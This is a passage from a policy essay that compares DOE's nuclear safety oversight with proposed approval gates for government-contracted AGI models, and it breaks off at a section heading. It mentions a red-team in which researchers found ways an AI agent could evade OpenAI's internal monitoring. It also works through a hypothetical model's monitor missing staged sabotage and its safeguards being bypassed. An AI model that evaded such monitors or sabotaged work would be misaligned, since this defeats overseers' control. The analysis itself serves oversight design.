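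DOE can also replace the contractor, as it did at Los Alamos in 2018. That change was only partial, because the University of California was a partner in both the old and the new company.

### Federal staff on the floor

These penalties depend on somebody noticing the violation. DOE assigns technically trained federal employees, called facility representatives, to particular hazardous facilities. They watch the work, talk to operators and check conditions against the safety basis, and they can stop work that puts people in immediate danger.

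A funding lapse can easily reduce this presence, as happened in fiscal 2026. Six of NNSA's seven field offices eventually kept facility representatives on duty for some tasks, but DNFSB (2026) found that those tasks did not necessarily match the work the contractors were doing. Some contractors continued significant work with little daily federal observation. The Safety Board and the NRC classify their resident inspectors as essential staff who keep working through a lapse.

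Staff losses have affected other oversight too. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported GAO's finding that NNSA had lost more staff than it had gained in recent hiring.

### How indemnity changes the incentive

In 2005, Congress limited the government's cover for a contractor's accident liability to $10 billion, and the limit has since risen with inflation. The cover extends to subcontractors and suppliers, and it applies even if the contractor was grossly negligent. During the debate over the 1988 law, the Senate rejected an amendment that would have made contractors pay in such cases. Congress added the fines and criminal penalties instead.

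An accident that would cost the public $5 billion and has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in a given year has an expected cost of $500,000 a year. A contractor that had to pay the full cost would have reason to spend up to that much to prevent it, but indemnity removes that reason.

But the incentive that indemnity removes is smaller than this suggests. Many DOE contractors are companies with few assets that their parent firms created to hold a single contract. A company with $200 million in assets can't lose more than $200 million, so the same accident would justify spending only $20,000 a year on prevention. Without indemnity, such a company might go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid. Indemnity at least compensates them, but the motive for caution then has to come from fees, fines and inspections.

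An AI developer would be harder to influence through its contract fee. A DOE contractor's operating company exists to earn that fee, but an AI company has commercial customers and could treat the government contract as a small part of its business. Fines would also have to be much larger. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set a minimum of $1 million a day, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. An order to stop training or withdraw a model would matter far more to such a company.

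### What the Safety Board can do

Congress gave the Board five seats, for nuclear safety experts whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to the same party. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), about 110 employees oversee some 100 facilities at ten sites. Resident inspectors at five of the sites report weekly, and engineers report monthly on the rest. The Board publishes these reports, and much of what outsiders know about the weapons plants comes from them.

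The Board can investigate, hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and set deadlines for DOE to report to it. Its strongest tool is a formal recommendation. The Board must publish the recommendation for comment, and the energy secretary must answer it in writing. If the secretary accepts, DOE must carry out its plan within a year or explain the delay to Congress. The secretary may also reject a recommendation, including on grounds of cost. The Board can't fine anyone, cancel an approval or stop work.

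The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has authority only over facilities that serve national security. It has no role at civilian test reactors such as Oklo's, so DOE's fastest approvals had no equivalent outside reviewer. It also does not oversee Navy reactors, shipments of nuclear material or weapons design.

The Board has issued about 60 recommendations since 1990, and DOE has accepted most of them at least in part. The latest four have had mixed results:

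| Recommendation | Subject | DOE's answer | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-1 | Accident controls at Pantex | Accepted | Closed in January 2025 |
| 2019-2 | Protecting workers at Savannah River's tritium facilities | Rejected | DOE missed an April 2026 deadline for its annual report on improvements |
| 2020-1 | DOE's nuclear safety rules | Rejected in part, accepted in 2021 | 11 of 17 milestones complete by October 2024; important ones overdue |
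| 2023-1 | Moving radioactive material by road within sites | Accepted | Plan issued in October 2024 |

The Board issued the last of these in January 2024. It began at Los Alamos, where the laboratory had not analyzed what would happen if a vehicle carrying radioactive material went off a steep cliff.

DOE's acceptance of a Board recommendation does not guarantee that it will act. The overdue work on Recommendation 2020-1 includes new versions of the standards for categorizing facilities and for reviewing safety bases. Lee (2026), reporting to Congress as the Board's only member, wrote that DOE had declined to give a completion date until it better understood the effects of changes within the department. DNFSB told Congress in July that in the first half of 2026 DOE had delivered none of the actions it owed on open recommendations.

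The Board can also influence projects without issuing formal recommendations. In 2010 and 2011 its staff confirmed whistleblowers' warnings about the design of Hanford's waste treatment plant, which led to changes. Malone's *Nuclear weapons safety oversight in decline with Trump, Biden inaction* adds that the contractors later paid $125 million to settle claims, which they denied, that they had used defective equipment and illegally lobbied to weaken federal oversight.

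Much of the DNFSB's routine influence comes through comments on DOE's draft standards. According to DNFSB (2026), NNSA adopted most of the staff's suggestions for its explosives safety standard in the previous fiscal year, but DOE did not restore the requirements for safety software or the mandatory industry standard for quality assurance that it had removed. In December 2025 NNSA also canceled its directives for regular headquarters reviews of how well field offices oversee nuclear safety. Those reviews had supported the Central Technical Authority, the official who must agree to some of the hardest approvals.

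Two outside assessments in 2018 found that hostility among the Board's members had damaged morale and made the Board less effective. By 2025 it had carried out 36 of 41 recommendations for improving its management, and its staff satisfaction score had risen from about 39 to 70 out of 100. But three of its five seats were empty at the time of GAO's review.

### A board with one member

The Board needs three members for a quorum, which it lost on 31 January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Thomas Summers left that October, and Patricia Lee has been the only member since. Her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from DOE.

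In September 2025 GAO warned that after a year without a quorum, the Board could offer essentially only nonbinding advice. The Board's recommendations had never bound DOE to act, but the secretary had to answer them publicly. The Board reached the one-year mark at the end of January 2026 and can no longer issue recommendations or hold hearings, though inspections and staff reports continue.

The White House told the Seattle Times in autumn 2025 that it was interviewing possible nominees, but no new member appears to have joined the Board since. Lee was still the only confirmed member in mid-September 2026, according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026), prepared for a November briefing, again criticized the White House for failing to nominate enough members.

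This is partly a flaw in the law. A new member's five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat expires, even if the seat stays empty for years, so Lee had about three years left when she was sworn in. Since 2020, members have been able to stay past their terms only to preserve a quorum, so Summers had to leave once the Board had lost its quorum. Congress meant the limit to remove members who could not work together, but the limit left the Board more exposed to a president who doesn't nominate replacements.

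### What DOE withheld, and why

In fiscal 2025 DOE gave the Board more than 3,000 documents in answer to 181 requests, according to DOE's own account. In January 2026 Lee reported delays but no formal refusals. Over the next six months DOE explicitly refused eight requests, all of them for information from NNSA:

| Request | NNSA's answer |
|---|---|
| To listen to a regular safety call with its sites | Only NNSA and its contractors may take part; it sent the written presentations |
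| Nevada field office reports and startup notices | Supplied after removing material on facilities outside the Board's authority |
| Nevada's schedule of safety basis work | Supplied with similar deletions |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 field office | Deliberative or made before a final decision |
| To attend planning meetings on infrastructure | Made before a final decision, and largely about other facilities |
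| Technical reviews behind the Pantex exemptions | For internal use |
| To attend meetings on subcritical experiments | The Board would not receive an invitation, following an internal review |
| Schedules of those experiments | Beyond the Board's mission |

Subcritical experiments use explosives and plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Board needs the schedules to know when dangerous work will happen. The safety basis schedule lets its staff raise concerns while a contractor is still writing an analysis. Otherwise, they may not learn of the analysis until federal officials have approved it.

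Several refusals followed a 10 March 2026 memo from two senior officials, one at NNSA and one at DOE's cleanup office. DNFSB (2026) attached the memo to a letter of complaint. The officials argued that the Board is an advisory body, that it may review only standards already in force, and that DOE must protect the president's and the secretary's private deliberations. They told field staff to send doubtful requests to headquarters and its lawyers before providing anything.

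DOE has held similar views before. Dan Brouillette, energy secretary in the first Trump administration, told Congress in 2020 that DOE was the sole regulator of these sites, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 24 No. 14*. A 2018 DOE order had already tried to limit what the Board could see, and Congress responded by amending the law.

On most of these points, the Board has the better legal argument. The statute entitles it to the information that "the Board considers necessary", and the secretary may refuse only a person who lacks the right security clearance or doesn't need the information. The 2020 amendments also bar the Board from publishing deliberative information it receives from DOE, a rule that would make little sense if the Board had no right to receive any. DOE has a stronger case when it withholds material that concerns only civilian buildings,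 but the Board can't check whether a deletion was proper without seeing the deleted text.

The restrictions have already prevented at least one safety review. The Board's staff wanted to examine electrical testers that workers at Pantex connect to nuclear explosives, since a stray current could be dangerous. NNSA met with the staff twice, then suspended cooperation on 11 March, the day after the memo, while it considered whether the Board had authority over the subject.

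In Nevada, the Board's staff tried for five months to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory for subcritical experiments. NNSA's own experts had concluded that an exemption from DOE's fire safety requirements was not technically justifiable. NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption while the Board was still waiting for a meeting.

DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026) records that the Board's staff raised the matter with the Nevada office's lawyers. The dispute was still going on in late November, when Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) covered the restrictions at the Nevada site. DOE did not immediately comment when ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reported the July complaint.

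Nobody has shown that the missing quorum or the refusals have caused an accident. A GAO director said in October 2025 that her agency had seen no evidence of declining safety, though she considered the worry rational. On 28 October 2026, a fire at the Savannah River National Laboratory released radioactive material. *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026), a page by the local campaign group SRS Watch, links to the group's reports that the Board had warned about fire suppression at the laboratory.

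### Handing the job to the NRC

An independent regulator with legal powers would not have to ask DOE for cooperation. In December 1995, a committee appointed by Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary concluded that outside agencies should regulate nearly all safety at DOE's nuclear facilities. A year later, O'Leary announced that DOE would ask Congress to transfer regulation of the facilities to the NRC over about ten years.

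Her successor, Federico Peña, decided to test the idea first. Between 1997 and 1999, NRC staff reviewed and inspected three sites as if they were the regulator, though without legal power. The sites were Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a radiochemical facility at Oak Ridge and a storage pool for spent fuel at Savannah River.

The NRC concluded that it could regulate all three with few changes to the facilities and that most of the legal and technical problems had solutions. DOE drew the opposite conclusion from the same trials. In 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson told Congress that the benefits did not justify the cost, and DOE dropped the plan. The Safety Board also opposed a transfer of the defense facilities.

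Supporters cited DOE's conflict of interest and argued that the public would trust an independent regulator more. Opponents cited old buildings that might never meet licensing standards, the secrecy of weapons work, and the NRC's lack of experience with it. They also asked how a regulator could penalize a government owner whose repairs depended on money from Congress. The trials could not settle the dispute because none of the three sites built weapons. They provide good evidence that the NRC could regulate a research laboratory, but little evidence about whether it could regulate a plant like PF-4.

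In March 1997 the NRC took over from DOE in regulating two uranium enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio, which DOE had leased to a government corporation that was about to be privatized. Both plants kept running, which weakens the claim that an old DOE plant could never operate under an outside regulator. But these plants sold fuel to power companies, so secrecy and urgent military orders caused less trouble there.

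The NRC's independence is also less secure than it was in the 1990s. In 2025 President Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson and ordered independent agencies to submit major rules to the White House for review. A separate AI regulator would need its own protection against the removal of its members, and funding that did not depend on the program it regulated.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

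The closest arrangements in AI began in autumn 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like its own employees have. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November, covers agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI systems.

| | Safety Board | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
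|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Agreement with the company | Agreements with the company |
| Access | Whatever the Board considers necessary, though DOE now refuses some of it | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Control over reports | The Board publishes but must protect secret and deliberative information | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
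| Duty to respond | The secretary must answer formal recommendations in writing | None in law | None in law |
| How it could end | Congress could abolish the Board, or a president could leave it without members | No law requires Anthropic to continue | No law requires OpenAI to continue |

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily presence but not their powers. A bank can't send its examiners away, and their agency can order the bank to change what it is doing. METR can't issue such orders, and it has none of the Safety Board's statutory rights to subpoena witnesses, set deadlines for replies or take refusals to Congress.

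In practice, the evaluators may still see more than the Board does. They don't need a quorum or Senate approval to work, and six people at one company is a lot compared with the 70 or so technical staff who cover about 100 nuclear facilities. OpenAI's use of four organizations also makes it less likely that a problem one group misses will decide the result, although METR works at both companies, so a mistake in its methods could affect both.

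An earlier test at OpenAI suggests what such access can achieve. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR reported several ways an agent could escape notice. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began, but by the time METR published, it was monitoring every such run for its most capable models. DOE, by comparison, has left some of the Board's requests unanswered for a year.

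That speed depended on the company wanting the answer. A harder test will come when an evaluator's finding would delay an important release, and the company must either accept the delay or narrow the evaluator's access. The Safety Board has statutory backing, yet it now faces refusals from DOE after most of three decades of cooperation.

These evaluators also watch only the developer. They do some of the work of DOE's facility representatives, but no outside body has a legal right to examine how the Commerce Department decides which models may be released, or to read the evidence for its decisions.

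## Designing a sign-off for a contractor-run AGI program

A designer who adopts DOE's sequence of steps must still decide who holds power at each step. The main choices are the legal basis of the duty, who signs, what happens after a missed deadline, and how to handle exemptions, publication and emergencies.

### Statute, regulation or contract

A contract clause is the quickest way to require a sign-off, because the government can write one into any agreement it is about to make, but the government can drop the clause just as quickly. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon by memo to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which it buys AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A later secretary could delete a sign-off clause in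 the same way, and the office deleting it would often be the one waiting to use the model.

A regulation is harder to change, but an agency needs authority from Congress to issue one. A statute can go further than either by covering models that companies train with their own money, giving reviewers a separate budget and letting a contractor go to court. However, the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which would cover a model the government never paid for but may not cover a government-owned model that only federal agencies use. An AGI program needs a provision for that case, because its most capable models might never be sold.

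Congress could also leave a gap in regulation by overriding state AI laws years before federal tests are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes one proposed framework for depending on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that do not exist yet. Hashim and colleagues pointed out that the three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department avoid this gap because none of them overrides stronger state laws.

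A program could start with a contract clause and later replace it with a statute that contains the prohibition, names the signer and guarantees access to the courts.

### The signer, and who can remove that person

A cabinet secretary can stop a program and must answer to Congress for it, but usually wants it to succeed. An official closer to the work, like the head of a DOE field office, knows more but has less power to resist a superior. The head of a separate agency with a fixed term would be more independent than either. A board would limit the effect of one bad appointment, but a president can disable a board by leaving its seats empty, as the Safety Board's history shows.

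The head of a separate agency seems the best person to sign, because one named person then has to explain each decision. A fixed term may not protect that person, since President Trump has fired a member of the NRC, but Congress could keep a president from getting a quick approval by replacing the signer. If the signer left while an application was pending, a career deputy named in the statute would finish the review, and any approval in the next 60 days would need a second signature from outside the agency.

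### When a deadline passes without an answer

If an application passes automatically when the agency does not respond, an official cannot stall it to punish a company or help its competitor. But anyone who wanted weaker review could get it by cutting the reviewing staff, because unread applications would pass. If an application needs explicit approval, as it does under section 830.207, a shortage of reviewers delays the contractor but leaves the public no worse protected.

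A large training run or a release should not go ahead without the official's explicit approval. To protect the contractor against stalling, an official who missed the deadline for a decision would have to send written reasons to the contractor and to Congress, and the contractor could ask a court to order a decision, though not an approval. A change that only strengthens a safeguard, such as closing a newly discovered way around the developer's protections, should go ahead if the official doesn't respond within a day or two.

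### Exemptions

Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the White House planned in August to leave lower-cost "open" models out of its voluntary vetting. The exemption spares small developers a burden they can hardly manage, and most cheap models are less capable than the best ones. But cost is a poor indicator of danger because distillation can transfer a dangerous skill cheaply, and nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public.

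A program could grant exemptions for whole classes of models through public rulemaking, so that critics can point out gaps before an exemption takes effect. An exemption for a single project should come from someone other than the official who needs the project finished. It should also expire, so that the contractor has to make the case again when the model or its use has changed.

### What to publish

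Full publication would help attackers by showing them which attacks a safeguard failed to stop. But publishing nothing favors companies that already know the test, because they can prepare for it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to release its framework, which mainly the large companies had seen. Open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Conner noted that outsiders also could not tell whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

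The criteria, the signer's name, the date, the conditions and the number of dissenting reviewers can all be public without helping an attacker. Test details can go to cleared reviewers outside the program. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept the outputs of AI entirely on institutional faith, but the public would have to accept an approval that way if it were announced without supporting information.

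### Emergencies

An official may need to stop a model quickly or start using one quickly, and stopping is easier to reverse. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu, the House Democrats' new caucus chair, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers before the current session ends (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

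One official should be able to order a stop that takes effect at once, because people could die while a committee deliberates. The order should lapse after perhaps 14 days unless a court or a second official confirms it. Otherwise, a stop meant to be temporary could ruin a company without anyone reviewing the reasons. The power to throttle the model instead of stopping it is also useful, because hospitals or network defenders may depend on it and a sudden cutoff could do harm.

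Requests to start a model in an emergency deserve more suspicion. During a cyberattack, officials might want to use a model that reviewers have not finished testing. The law could allow a shorter review if the model is used for one stated purpose, with a fixed number of copies and an end date. It should still require every signature that an ordinary approval needs, because people who want to avoid review will otherwise claim emergencies.

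### One model at three gates

Suppose a contractor plans to train a model called Heron using 10²⁷ operations, ten times as many as the largest run the government has approved. The contractor needs one sign-off to train the model, another to use it as an agent on the company's own work, and a third to release it. The figures in this example are illustrative.

| | Larger training run | Internal use as an agent | Release to users |
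|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor submits | Planned compute and data, forecasts from smaller models, a security plan and proposed hold points | A list of systems Heron may touch, a limit on copies, and test results for the monitor | A safety case for the safeguards, an operating range, and plans for expansion and withdrawal |
| The official checks | Past forecasts against results, the security of the data center, and whether the run really stops on command | The monitor, with staged sabotage that the contractor has not seen | The safeguards, with attackers the government hires, and the running system on every route |
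| Ground for refusal | The forecast is too uncertain to rule out a dangerous skill | The monitor misses more than the safety case claims | Repairs take too long after someone defeats a safeguard |
| Time | 30 days | 21 days | 45 days, including an on-site readiness review |

At the training gate, the data center's security is good enough for a model that solves up to 50 percent of a set of network break-in tasks. Thieves would try much harder to steal the weights of a more capable model. The contractor forecasts 38 percent, give or take 8 points, which is below the limit even at the top of that range. But the reviewers check its earlier forecasts against actual results and find that one was 15 points too low. An error of that size would put Heron at 53 percent. The official refuses to approve the full run. The contractor can either strengthen its security first or train to 2 × 10²⁶ operations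 and make a new forecast from the result. It strengthens its security and gets approval 30 days after resubmitting.

The contractor then wants 2,000 copies of the finished model to work on its code. Its safety case claims that the monitor catches at least 99 percent of attempted sabotage, because it caught all 100 attempts that staff staged. That is too few. A monitor that catches only 97 percent would still pass such a test about one time in 20:

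0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048

To support a claim of 99 percent with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch about 300 attempts in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The reviewers stage 300 of their own and the monitor misses nine, so sabotage would get through about three times as often as the contractor claimed. The official refuses access to the training code, where one planted flaw could affect every later model, but lets Heron work on isolated projects while the contractor improves the monitor.

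At the release gate, the contractor claims that its staff can fix any general bypass of the safeguards within a day. The government's attackers find one that takes five days to fix. If outsiders found a new bypass every 30 days, the safeguards could be bypassed about 17 percent of the time, instead of the 3 percent expected with one-day fixes. The official refuses a general release but approves release to vetted users, who have less reason to attack the safeguards and more to lose if caught.

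None of the three refusals ends the project, though the official must also have the power to end it.

### The cost in lead time

If every application succeeded the first time, the three reviews would take 96 days. The contractor can prepare its hardware during the first review, so release would come 66 days after a model is finished. A program with a six-month lead would lose more than a third of it to review, and a program two months ahead would lose its entire lead. Internal use may matter more than release in a race, because a model that speeds up research helps build the next one. Review would delay internal use by 21 days for each new model.

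That is a real drawback, and supporters of review sometimes play it down, but two things make it easier to accept. First, the training gate is also a security inspection, and a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the weights. Second, the present arrangement already causes delays, and a developer can plan around a known 45 days more easily than around a delay it can't predict. According to the Center for American Progress, the government held back the general release of GPT-5.6 from 26 June to 8 July 2026 under criteria that nobody had published.

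Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting partly because the United States has long checked products that could affect health and safety before they go on sale. This precedent applies less well to an AGI race, because delaying a medicine does not give a foreign military an advantage. When the lead over foreign rivals really is short, the signer should be able to shorten the tests and knowingly accept more risk. A written decision to do so is better than a full review that everyone knows is a formality because of a political deadline.

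### Approving what nobody fully understands

Neither officials nor the people who trained a frontier model can trace how it reaches an answer. The lack of methods and assessors that the Institute for Security and Technology listed strengthens the objection, since even an expert reviewer would lack agreed tests for some of the worst outcomes.

An official doesn't need a complete theory of the model to judge a narrower claim. The reviewers at Heron's second gate only needed to count how often the monitor failed. The Pentagon already works this way to some extent. Before the Pentagon uses a new version of Claude, it and its cloud suppliers run their own security tests and compare the model's answers with those of earlier models and people. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. So a government customer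 can test a contractor's model independently, although it is easier to test whether a model does its job than whether it would hide something.

The objection is strongest at the training gate, where the model does not exist yet. If an official cannot tell what ten times the compute will produce, the sensible response is to consider a smaller increase. The official may still be able to judge a doubling, and should refuse if even that is too uncertain.

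### Bad approvals behind classification

Much of an AGI program would be classified, so officials could keep a careless approval secret along with the classified information in it. Outside reviewers with security clearances would help only if they had a legal right to the documents, because an agency that controls access could withhold the files that would embarrass it.

Courts can also expose weak reasoning. When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its supply chain in March 2026, the company did not see the underlying determination until it sued. In the record, the government's whole rationale for its actions was a four-page memo, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called it "slim". But a contractor has no reason to sue over an approval it wanted, so someone else needs the right to challenge approvals in court, such as the outside reviewer or a state whose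 residents would bear the risk.

### A signature as cover

After an accident, the contractor could point to the government's approval, and the official could point to the contractor's analysis. Each might therefore take less care than if it had sole responsibility. The government's 2011 approval of a flawed dose calculation for PF-4 shows that a reviewer can approve an analysis without catching its errors.

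The law can remove part of this comfort by stating that approval is no defense for a contractor that left out evidence or broke a condition. Officials should record which results would have led them to refuse approval, which makes it harder to claim later that nobody could have known. The program's record of what each review changed would also help. If two years of reviews had changed nothing, the contractors might be unusually careful, but more likely the reviewers were signing off on decisions already made. Congress should then rebuild the process or stop funding it.

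### When the approving government is the danger

A nuclear safety basis protects people from accidents at a facility, but it doesn't govern what the government does with the product. At PF-4, DOE's reviewers approve a safety analysis that covers a fire among plutonium cores, while a separate chain of command decides whether to use the weapons that contain them.

The official who signs off on an AI model learns what it can do before almost anyone else, and may set conditions on who gets it. If the model is good at surveillance, hacking or persuasion, a small group that controls it could do work that once took thousands of people, some of whom would have refused, resigned or talked to a reporter. A government that can replace those people with copies of a model loses that check on its conduct, and the contractor that trains and runs the model may be one of the few parties left that can refuse.

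The Center for American Progress gives examples of what an unwritten approval power could allow. An administration could name one political party a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election and leave out the other. It could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested, or secretly demand changes to what a model tells its users. These examples are hypothetical and come from a critic of the administration, but officials could do all of these things without falsifying a safety finding, just by using discretion that nobody else could see.

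A sign-off could also make it harder for a contractor to refuse to run a system for a particular purpose. The contractor would depend on the same government for permission to train and sell every later model. Once an official had certified the system as safe, a refusal would also seem to put the contractor's views above the government's.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic tested a contractor's ability to refuse. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred mass surveillance of Americans and the use of lethal weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

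That autumn the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might compel it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense.

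Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. NNSA told its teams to pause work involving Anthropic's models.

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims. A month later, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

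| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A defense procurement law on sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | A 2018 procurement law on manipulation by "any person" |
| Must the company have a hostile motive? | The company did not meet the statute's definition of a risk | No, its ability and willingness to restrict the product are enough |
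| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because the company refused an essential contract term |
| Did the company get a fair hearing? | No, it should have had one before the penalties | Yes, a hearing afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

The exclusion under the 2018 law has stayed in force throughout. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, in an order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A week after the California ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

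On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the rehearing. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

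### What the dispute shows about refusal

The government's side has a serious argument that an elected government should decide how its armed forces fight, within the law, and that giving a company a veto would also concentrate power, in unelected executives. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit found that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped tasks for government users more than once, and that a disagreement over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed.

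The California record weakens the practical part of that argument. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The two disputed limits existed only in the contract. The company had also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the military can't keep using an old one forever. That is a fair point about future models, but the Pentagon tests each version before using it and could reject one that failed.

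Critics of the government have a stronger case on the penalty than on the contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California confirmed that the Pentagon was free to buy another model. Instead, the Pentagon threatened to treat Anthropic as both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her D.C. Circuit dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, though CCIA is a technology trade association whose members sell to the government and have an interest in the result.

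The majority's definitions could reach ordinary safety decisions too. It read "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow, and it required no bad motive. When Charles McMillan paused PF-4 in 2013, he denied the government the use of a plutonium plant that NNSA had approved, and he was right to. An AI contractor's director who paused an approved model after finding a fault might also fit that definition. The label would not follow automatically, because the secretary would still have to find the exclusion necessary for national security and conclude that no milder measure was reasonably available. But a director who knew about the Anthropic case would have a reason to hesitate before pausing a model.

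The government used procurement rules against Anthropic in March and export controls in June, so officials have already used power over AI companies without a sign-off law. Such a law could give them less discretion than they have now if it included published criteria and court review. Without those limits, it would permanently add to their existing powers.

### A second signature

The law could require someone outside the program to approve the internal use and release of the most capable models. Requiring approval from a second executive official would stop a colleague who was acting alone or had a financial interest. This would offer much less protection against a president, who could pressure or dismiss both officials.

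A court would be more independent. Federal judges already approve secret national security surveillance through the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which granted nearly every application in its first three decades. The government may have brought only strong cases, or the judges may have deferred too easily after hearing only one side. A similar court for AI should therefore include a lawyer with a security clearance who argues against approval. The judges should decide whether a proposed use is within the law and the approved limits, not whether the model is technically safe.

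The signer's power can also be narrower. The official who judges safety should not choose which companies, agencies or parties get access. If a safety case requires vetted users, the law can set the vetting criteria in advance and admit any applicant who meets them. This would prevent most of the favoritism that the Center for American Progress described, and it would add almost no delay.

The program could back up the signatures by encrypting Heron's weights so that loading them on new machines required one key from the program and another from the outside body. Someone with a running copy could still misuse it, so the outside body would also need to see a log of what the copies were doing.

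### Notice to Congress

Notice is easy to give, but it did little in the Anthropic case. The defense procurement law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees why he was excluding a supplier. He sent letters that did not describe any less intrusive measures he had considered, and the exclusion took effect anyway.

Notice to Congress would be more useful if it arrived before the decision took effect. The leaders of both parties on the relevant committees would get the safety case, the dissents and a description of the intended government uses. They would have perhaps 15 days to object, and technical staff with security clearances would help them understand the material. The contractor should be free to speak to them directly, because otherwise they would hear only from the department that wanted the approval.

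The Center for American Progress also suggests letting Congress override decisions to restrict a model. An override is hard to use because Congress generally has to pass a law to reverse an executive decision, and the president can veto that law. For the riskiest government uses, approval could instead expire after a year unless Congress renewed it, so the president would have to persuade Congress to let the use continue. That protection would fail if the same party controlled both branches and supported the misuse, which is one reason to also involve a court.

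### Conditions that bind the government too

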